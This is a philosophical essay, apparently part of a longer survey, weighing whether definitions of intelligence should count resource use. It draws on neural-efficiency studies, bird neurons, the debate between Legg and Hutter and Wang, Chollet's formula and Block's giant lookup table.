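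"Efficiency" also has other meanings in this field. *Developmental stability of task-rest neural efficiency in youth* uses the term for how similar the brain's pattern of connections during a task is to its pattern at rest. Smaller changes between the two are associated with higher intelligence, and some researchers infer that the brain was already well prepared for the task. They may be right, but a person can score well on this measure without using fewer resources.

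### Cheaper neurons in birds

Comparisons between species avoid some of these difficulties because the differences are much larger. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues found that bird neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian neurons. Von Eugen says in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that the gap is too large for size alone to explain, although smaller neurons should use less.

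This may help explain how small animals can support such capable brains. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to *Bird brains*. A macaw's 20-gram brain, for example, has as many neurons as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain, according to Scientific American. Twice as many neurons, each using a third of the fuel, would need roughly two-thirds of the energy.

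Suppose two crows learn equally fast, remember the same hiding places and make the same tools, but one has neurons that need three times as much glucose. Under a resource-minimisation account that counts energy, the other crow is more intelligent. Most people would say only that it needs less food. This resembles the case of the machine that became cheaper to use because the rent on its chip fell.

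Neurons that use little energy could still make birds more intelligent indirectly, by letting them support more neurons. In that case the energy saving helps cause their intelligence, but a bird that saved energy without growing more neurons would be no more intelligent.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated glucose use per neuron in six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that it varied by only 40 percent. A brain's total energy use therefore rises roughly in line with its number of neurons, and human intelligence doesn't seem to depend on neurons that use unusually little energy. We achieve far more than a mouse does, but our brains also use far more energy, so a definition that counts energy must specify how to weigh it against achievement before it can rank us above the mouse.

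A defender of economy could exclude the resources that tissue uses and count only what depends on the animal's method, such as the number of attempts it needs to open a box. This gives the right answer about the two crows. But then neither the evidence from bird neurons nor most research on neural efficiency can support the definition, because that research measures the brain's fuel use and activity, not the number of steps in a person's reasoning.

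### Why a correlation would not be enough

Even if every study had agreed with Haier's, and people with higher intelligence always used less glucose, that wouldn't show that using less is part of what intelligence is. Similarly, fit people tend to have a low resting heart rate, but a pill that slows the heart doesn't make anyone fit.

The correlation between intelligence and economy could have several causes. A well-connected brain might both solve more problems and use less energy. Or understanding a problem might make it easier, so that the saving results from intelligence. Economy could also be a cause of intelligence, as it may be in birds. All of these explanations are compatible with defining intelligence by achievement alone.

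The design of the studies also shows that the researchers treated intelligence as separate from low energy use. Haier and colleagues measured intelligence with a test that did not include glucose use, and then asked whether the two were related. If low energy use were part of intelligence by definition, a complete score would have needed the scanner as well as the test. In the nine studies where brain activity rose with intelligence, researchers concluded that the hypothesis had failed, not that the people with the best scores were less intelligent than they had seemed.

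Science sometimes turns a discovery into a definition. People once identified gold by its colour and weight, and chemists now define it by its atomic number. The change was justified because every sample of gold has the same atomic number, which explains the metal's other properties. A defender of defining intelligence by economy can cite this precedent, but the link between intelligence and brain energy has too many exceptions to justify a similar step, and it explains much less.

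People judge intelligence partly by economy of time, and much less by economy of energy. Many intelligence tests have time limits, and people call someone "quick" to compliment their mind, but hardly anyone asks how much energy an answer took. Sternberg (2018), in *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, instead treats mental speed, along with attention and working memory, as a limit on how well people can use their thinking skills, and adds that accuracy matters at least as much as speed. On his view, a faster mind can do more in the time it has, which is a reason to value speed even if intelligence consists only in what a person manages to do.

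## Whether the resource requirement makes the concept too narrow

If people seldom ask how much energy a thought took, a definition that makes the answer matter may not fit the concept of intelligence. The charge that such a definition is too narrow can mean three things. No source separates them, so the following division is a reconstruction:

- Exclusion: the requirement rules out some systems that are intelligent.
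- Misranking: every system gets a score, but some of them end up in the wrong order.
- Redundancy: the requirement relies on a prior notion of information, and that notion could define intelligence without any mention of resources.

The resource requirement makes the concept too narrow only if some system meets all the other conditions for intelligence and deserves the name, but fails the condition on resources. Adding a condition to a definition doesn't always exclude anything. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so requiring equal angles as well would leave the same triangles. But a definition of birds that required flight would wrongly exclude penguins. Kilov raises this kind of problem when he objects that the standard of doing more with less would rule out most of what people do intelligently.

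A graded score that excludes no system can still rank systems in the wrong order. If we defined the size of a city as its population divided by its area, every city would have a size, but Monaco would be larger than Tokyo. Muehlhauser's ratio of optimization power to resources is a score of this type, and so is the "intelligence density" in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026). The paper compares intelligence density to temperature because every physical system has some, however little. A critic of these definitions has to find two systems that are ranked wrongly.

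### Superfluous or wrong

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", depending on whether limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality. If it is, every agent already has limits, so mentioning them adds nothing. They suggest that the limits in Kurzweil's definition may be superfluous in this way. If it isn't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful model of computation, and Legg and Hutter think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

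They also argue that we don't normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. They think that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller.

Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, who tests agents only on problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly with the problem's size. If a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems as well, Legg and Hutter would call those agents more intelligent, so they see no reason to build a practical restriction into the definition.

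The claim that resource limits are superfluous works against definitions that merely mention limits, but not against those that compare how much of a resource each system uses. All cars use energy, but how much they use still matters when we compare them.

The powerful computer is a less clear case than it seems. If it solves in three steps what takes our computers a billion years, it uses very little time, so it ranks very high on a resource-minimisation account that counts time. It scores low only if it succeeds by using enormous amounts of resources. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) also raises the possibility of an imaginary world where computation uses no resources. Nobody there would have a reason to count computation as a resource. Subtracting the resources it uses would leave achievement unchanged, while dividing by them would mean dividing by zero and give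 no score.

A rat that could do everything a person can is a better objection. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400, so dividing ability by brain mass would make this rat about 700 times as intelligent as the person. We would be amazed that so small a brain could do so much, but that is a judgment about how the brain is built. The case is similar to that of the two equally clever crows whose neurons need different amounts of glucose.

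A defender of economy can avoid this result by counting a different resource. Legg and Hutter stipulate that the rat learns as well as a human, so the two score equally if we count the examples each needs to learn something, as Chollet does. The rat is therefore evidence against counting tissue, energy or memory, but not against counting data. Legg and Hutter have some sympathy for counting data, and point out that their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from past data, which one could call "data efficient".

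They still consider getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key aim of AI research. This aim makes sense only if intelligence is separate from the computation used, since otherwise the computation would be counted twice.

### Wang's definition and his reply

Wang's definition is the one that Legg and Hutter's argument threatens most directly. Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings "with insufficient knowledge and resources". He takes insufficiency to involve three things, which a doctor in a busy emergency department can illustrate:

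- The system is finite. The doctor can think only so fast and remember so much, and has to manage these limits herself.
- It works in real time. New patients arrive while she is treating others, and a correct diagnosis may be worthless an hour late.
- It is open to new tasks. A patient may have a condition she has never seen, and she still has to do something sensible.

For Wang, adaptation means trying to use past experience to deal with what comes next, even if the attempt fails. If the doctor treats a new infection like similar ones she has seen, and it behaves differently, her decision was still adaptive. Adaptation must also happen within the lifetime of a single system, so he doesn't count the evolution of a species as intelligence.

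For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in computers. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he uses this contrast to explain why people often stop calling something AI once it works. Solving a problem for the first time takes intelligence because nobody yet has enough knowledge and resources, but computation is enough once there is a procedure that runs within the available resources.

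In the same work, Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that information systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties". A limited system also does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. The doctor, for example, has to decide which possible diagnoses to ignore. With an extra hour she could consider more of them, but she would still have to ignore some, whereas Legg and Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers everything.

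Wang also disputes their claim about how people normally judge intelligence. As far as he knows, every intelligence test has an explicit or implicit time limit. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which he says is basically what AIXI does.

The point about time limits is weak, because a limit that applies to everyone taking a test doesn't reward anyone for having a smaller brain or finishing early. The point about exhaustive search is stronger. Someone who opens a combination lock by trying all 10,000 codes has achieved as much as someone who worked out the code, but we would hardly call them equally clever.

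Even so, a difference in kind does not settle which kind of system should be called intelligent, and Wang leaves that question open. He also criticises attempts to define intelligence by copying the brain, because flying is not the same as flying like a bird. A critic could use the same comparison to argue that coping with scarcity is only the way animals and present machines are intelligent. Wang could answer that every physical system faces scarcity. He also warns that defining a concept as broadly as possible makes it trivial.

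The objection is correct that his definition excludes a computer with unlimited resources, but this matters little if nobody can build one. Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary usage requires a definition to fit only most cases, and it is hard to say how people would ordinarily describe a machine so far from their experience.

The rat is not an objection to Wang's definition, which requires a system to work with scarce resources but not to use them sparingly. A rat that adapted as well as a human, with the same shortage of time and knowledge, would be as intelligent as the human, and its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent.

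Efficiency does have a limited role in Wang's later work. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) considers how to compare versions of NARS, a reasoning system he designed around his definition. For the part of NARS that allocates time and memory, he says being more intelligent means using resources more efficiently. He expects such comparisons to leave some versions unranked.

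But when he compares NARS with humans and animals, he looks mainly at how fast performance improves with experience. Suppose one system's score on a set of problems stays at 90 for ten weeks, while another's rises from 20 to 60. By this standard, the second system is more intelligent, even though it is still less skilled. Since the rat learns as well as a human, the two would again count as equally intelligent.

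### Experts who never run short

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge and too few resources is a key marker of intelligence. But they call his definition "arguably too restrictive" because it might exclude two kinds of intelligent system.

The first is the Resilient Expert, which has so much knowledge, and so many ways of solving each problem, that it never runs short of resources. A nematode worm may not run short either, but only because it has simple goals and a stable environment. Crosby and Shevlin call such a creature a Resilient Idiot. The Expert, by contrast, has had to invest heavily. Their example of an Expert is the honeybee, which rarely if ever lacks what it needs to navigate, because it can use landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a running record of its own speed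 and direction.

Wang accepts that intelligent systems have enough knowledge and resources for some simple tasks, because his requirement that both be insufficient applies to their overall situation. Crosby and Shevlin therefore ask us to imagine an Expert that has plenty of both in every domain. They think it could still be intelligent.

Wang's definition may not exclude even this Expert. Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, and a system can have a capacity without using it, just as a swimmer can still swim when she is on land. If the Expert would find a new way home after someone moved all its landmarks, it can adapt even though it normally doesn't need to. The definition would then exclude only an Expert that would be helpless when it met something new. This reading is a reconstruction, since Wang does not discuss the case in these works.

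Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, defends Wang in general and doesn't mention the Expert, but two of his points are reasons not to worry about excluding an Expert of that kind. Even an hour's walk through a city involves so many interacting variables that nobody could work them all out in advance and store the results in a table. A complete Expert therefore couldn't exist in the physical world. He also thinks we would hardly call people intelligent if they only ever followed routines.

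The bee is still a difficult case because much of its ability to navigate comes from evolution, and Wang doesn't count inherited abilities as intelligence. By his definition, the bee's intelligence has to lie in what it learns during its life, such as the landmarks around its hive. Someone who sees the inherited ability itself as a sign of intelligence will find the definition too narrow.

Crosby and Shevlin's other case is the Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably find food or clothes. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because without our culture and technology we would struggle to build a shelter or treat an injury.

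The composer is less of a problem for Wang. No known procedure guarantees a great symphony, and nobody has time to try every combination of notes, so composing involves insufficient knowledge and resources. The composer may fail Wang's requirement to handle new tasks reasonably. But Wang counts the attempt, so a composer who burns dinner and tries a lower heat the next day is still adapting.

Crosby and Shevlin would keep insufficient resources as the "unifying theme" of the definition but give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it solves them. This would separate the bee from the worm, which Wang's condition alone does not do if neither ever runs short of resources.

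### Fast learners

Chen considers whether learning efficiency could serve as a universal definition of intelligence, and objects mainly that it would rank people and machines wrongly. Many studies show that children learn better than adults, so by this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Humans would also be far less intelligent than AI systems, which can learn hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. He says this ranking of humans below AI contradicts the prevailing view.

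Chen attributes this definition to Chollet but describes it as assuming unlimited data and computation. Chollet's definition, which Wang quotes in his 2022 paper, counts the experience a system needs against it, so an AI system that needs 100,000 examples where a person needs ten scores lower, however quickly it reads them. Chen's objection about AI therefore applies to a definition based on learning speed, but not to Chollet's.

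The objection about children is harder to answer. Chollet's formula can rank a child above an adult who reaches the same skill after the same training, if the adult started with more relevant knowledge. A defender could say that the formula measures the ability to learn, while an adult's judgment depends on knowledge gained over many years. But people use "intelligence" for both, so a definition that covers only the ability to learn leaves out part of the concept.

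Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. Suppose two students are learning vocabulary:

| Level reached | Student A | Student B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours | 20 hours | A |
| 95% | 40 hours | 25 hours | B |

Chen argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't need that assumption, because whoever uses it chooses the level of skill that counts as solving the task. But that choice is partly arbitrary, and if two students' learning rates change over time, it can determine which of them counts as more intelligent.

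### The giant lookup table

The best argument for counting resources comes from a thought experiment about a machine that could hold a conversation without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence depends on how a system processes information internally. He held that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

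To build the machine, people would list every possible conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which one speaker's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

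Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table can be intelligent. If an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic" table. Block's table might not score high under their definition, because it can only converse. But a larger table that listed a good action for every possible history in a huge number of environments would score very well.

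This is consistent, but far from how people use the word "intelligence". Looking up a line in a list, even a very long one, doesn't seem to require any intelligence. The people who wrote the list may have needed a great deal, but the machine only repeats their answers.

Counting memory gives a much more plausible result. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* applies the formula

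I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of cases a system handles and C is the size of its description in bits. A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001. Doubling the number of entries roughly halves the score, because log₂ N rises only from 10 to 11 while C doubles. For the table of 100-word conversations, log₂ N is about 1,300 and the score is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. If a program of 10,000 bits could handle the same conversations, it would score about 0.13.

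In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the table works but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each extra word multiplies the number of entries by 10,000, so a table for 20-word conversations needs about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

A compact program could not store all these replies, so it would have to produce them some other way. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* describes Aaronson as arguing that we would have to explain the program's efficiency by supposing that it can learn, reason and represent things abstractly. We associate these abilities with intelligence, so economy is good evidence of it here. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by David Dowe that uses the same idea. It would require a machine taking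 the Turing test to also have a compressed representation of the subject matter, which would rule out lookup tables.

This argument works only if memory is one of the resources counted. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) notes that a lookup table's size grows exponentially while its computing time stays the same. If time were the only resource counted, the table would rate as more intelligent than a person who stops to think.

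### Whether size is the reason

One objection to Block's argument is that his machine would be larger than the universe. In a passage quoted on Podchaser, he replies that the argument requires only that the machine be "logically possible, not that it be feasible". He is disputing an account of what intelligence means, and a machine that could never be built can still be a counterexample to that account.

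His answer also raises a problem for definitions by economy. Suppose that in the imaginary world where computation uses no resources, memory uses none either. A resource-minimisation account would then give no reason to rank the table below a person who gives the same answers. But the table still works by looking up replies that somebody else wrote, so if it is unintelligent in our world, it seems just as unintelligent there. This suggests that the table's size is only a symptom of what makes it unintelligent.

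Small tables support the same conclusion. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so a table with a good move for each fits easily on a cheap chip. The chip never loses, and it uses far less energy and memory than a child who plays the game. But it works the same way as Block's machine and seems no more intelligent.

A definition by economy can exclude both tables if it considers the range of tasks a system can do as well as the resources it uses. The noughts-and-crosses table needs little memory but can do only one thing, and Block's table can discuss anything only by using an absurd amount of memory. Only a system that has found patterns in its tasks can cover a wide range with a modest amount of memory. This defence does not appear in quite this form in any of these sources, but it is a natural extension of Aaronson's argument. It justifies counting resources in any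 world where memory is scarce, including ours.

Chollet's formula excludes the lookup table without counting memory. If a table already contains the complete solution to a task, solving it requires no generalisation, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and so is the score. The formula also gives a chess master zero for a puzzle whose solution she already knows, but she can show her intelligence on a new puzzle, whereas a table that stores every answer scores zero on every task.

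### How the accounts judge five cases

The remaining case is a discovery that takes a great deal of exploration. Suppose a chemist tests 3,000 compounds over ten years and finds a drug that nobody else has found. The table shows how the four families of account would judge her and the other cases:

| Case | Resource-minimisation | Resource-limitation | Achievement-only | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
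| Rat with human abilities | Above a human if brain size counts, level if only data counts | Level with a human | Level with a human | Level with a human |
| Unlimited computer | Depends on what its computation costs | Not intelligent | Highly intelligent | Intelligent |
| Giant lookup table | Almost zero if memory counts, high if only time counts | Not intelligent | Intelligent if its range is wide | Intelligent unless the account adds a condition |
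| Resilient Expert | Depends on whether past investment counts | Intelligent only if it can still adapt | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Costly discoverer | Below anyone who made the same discovery more cheaply | Intelligent if she learned as she went | Intelligent | Intelligent |

Legg and Hutter themselves judge the first three cases by achievement alone, and Wang's reply implies that the unlimited computer is not intelligent by his definition. Most of the other verdicts are inferred from the definitions.

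The informational accounts count the unlimited computer as intelligent because they set no limit on resources. The lookup table is a harder case for them, since retrieving a stored reply to reach a goal is enough for intelligence under Gershenson's definition, unless he adds a condition such as learning.

Whether the Resilient Expert is economical depends on which resources are counted and over what period. Its knowledge took a lot of resources to acquire but may let it do each task with few. Having several methods for the same task also looks wasteful in a short test. On a sunny day, a bee with only a sun compass would reach the same flowers as a bee that can also navigate in other ways, and it would need less equipment. Over a cloudy summer, however, the bee with several methods would find more food.

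Judging intelligence by economy sometimes gives the right answer in the chemist's case. Suppose a rival with the same information found the same drug after 30 tests because she understood the disease better. Most people would call the rival more intelligent, and a resource-minimisation account implies the same. Under an account based only on the result, the two are equally intelligent unless they are also tested on other problems.

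If a chemist uses many resources to find a drug that nobody else has found, there is no more economical success to compare with hers. Dividing achievement by resources used could then rank her below a technician who solved ten easy problems in an afternoon. Subtracting the resources used avoids this if the discovery is valuable enough. Under Wang's account, the assessment would depend on how she searched. She was adapting if each result influenced what she tested next, but working through a list until something succeeded would be closer to trying every code on a lock.

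### Whether a variable price answers the charge

A defender of economy might reply that the definition can't be too narrow if λ, the weight given to resource use, can vary, because setting λ to zero gives the achievement-only account.

This reply is mistaken because the formula gives a different definition of intelligence for each value of λ. Until someone chooses λ, the formula doesn't determine whether the rat is more intelligent than the human. We could set λ to zero for the rat and higher for the lookup table, but then we would be choosing λ to fit judgments we had already made.

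A single very low price does better. Suppose that achievement runs from 0 to 1, that each bit of memory costs 10⁻³⁰, and that the human brain holds 10¹⁵ bits and the rat's 10¹². These figures are only for illustration:

| System | Achievement | Memory in bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rat | 1 | 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Lookup table | 1 | at least 10⁴⁰⁰ | at least 10³⁷⁰ |

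The rat still scores higher than the human, but only by about a quadrillionth, a difference no test could detect. The lookup table gets an enormous negative score. With division, the rat would score 1,000 times as high as the human. Misranking is therefore a much more serious objection to Muehlhauser's ratio than to a definition that subtracts a small penalty.

The drawback is that economy hardly matters when the penalty for using resources is so small. Two systems with the same achievements would count as almost equally intelligent even if one used a million times as much memory as the other, provided neither used an astronomical amount. The penalty then works much like Omohundro's cap on resources. It can exclude brute force on an impossible scale, but it barely supports the idea that using less makes a system more intelligent.

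### Whether information could do the work alone

The redundancy charge has some basis, since a comparison of resource use like Lawrence's assumes that both systems have the same information. But it doesn't follow that information is enough to define intelligence. Equal information makes the comparison fair, just as a shared starting line makes a race fair without defining speed.

To show that the resource requirement makes the concept too narrow, a critic would need an informational account that classifies the difficult cases correctly without mentioning resources. The lookup table is an obstacle, because it holds and uses a vast amount of relevant information. One solution is to require the system to store its information compactly, as Dowe proposes for the Turing test. But the number of bits a system stores is also the amount of memory it occupies, so this requirement brings a resource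 back into the definition.

Another solution is to require learning. This excludes the table if we can look inside and see that its contents never change. The requirement doesn't help if we can observe only behaviour, because each of the table's replies depends on the whole conversation so far. If the judge teaches it a new word, it can use the word correctly five minutes later, as a person would.

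Informational accounts depend on assumptions about goals and, in Gershenson's case, on an observer's choices. Definitions by economy also need goals and a system boundary, so informational accounts have no clear advantage here. An achievement-only account need not specify what counts as useful information or which resources to include, but it classifies the giant lookup table as intelligent if the table succeeds widely enough.
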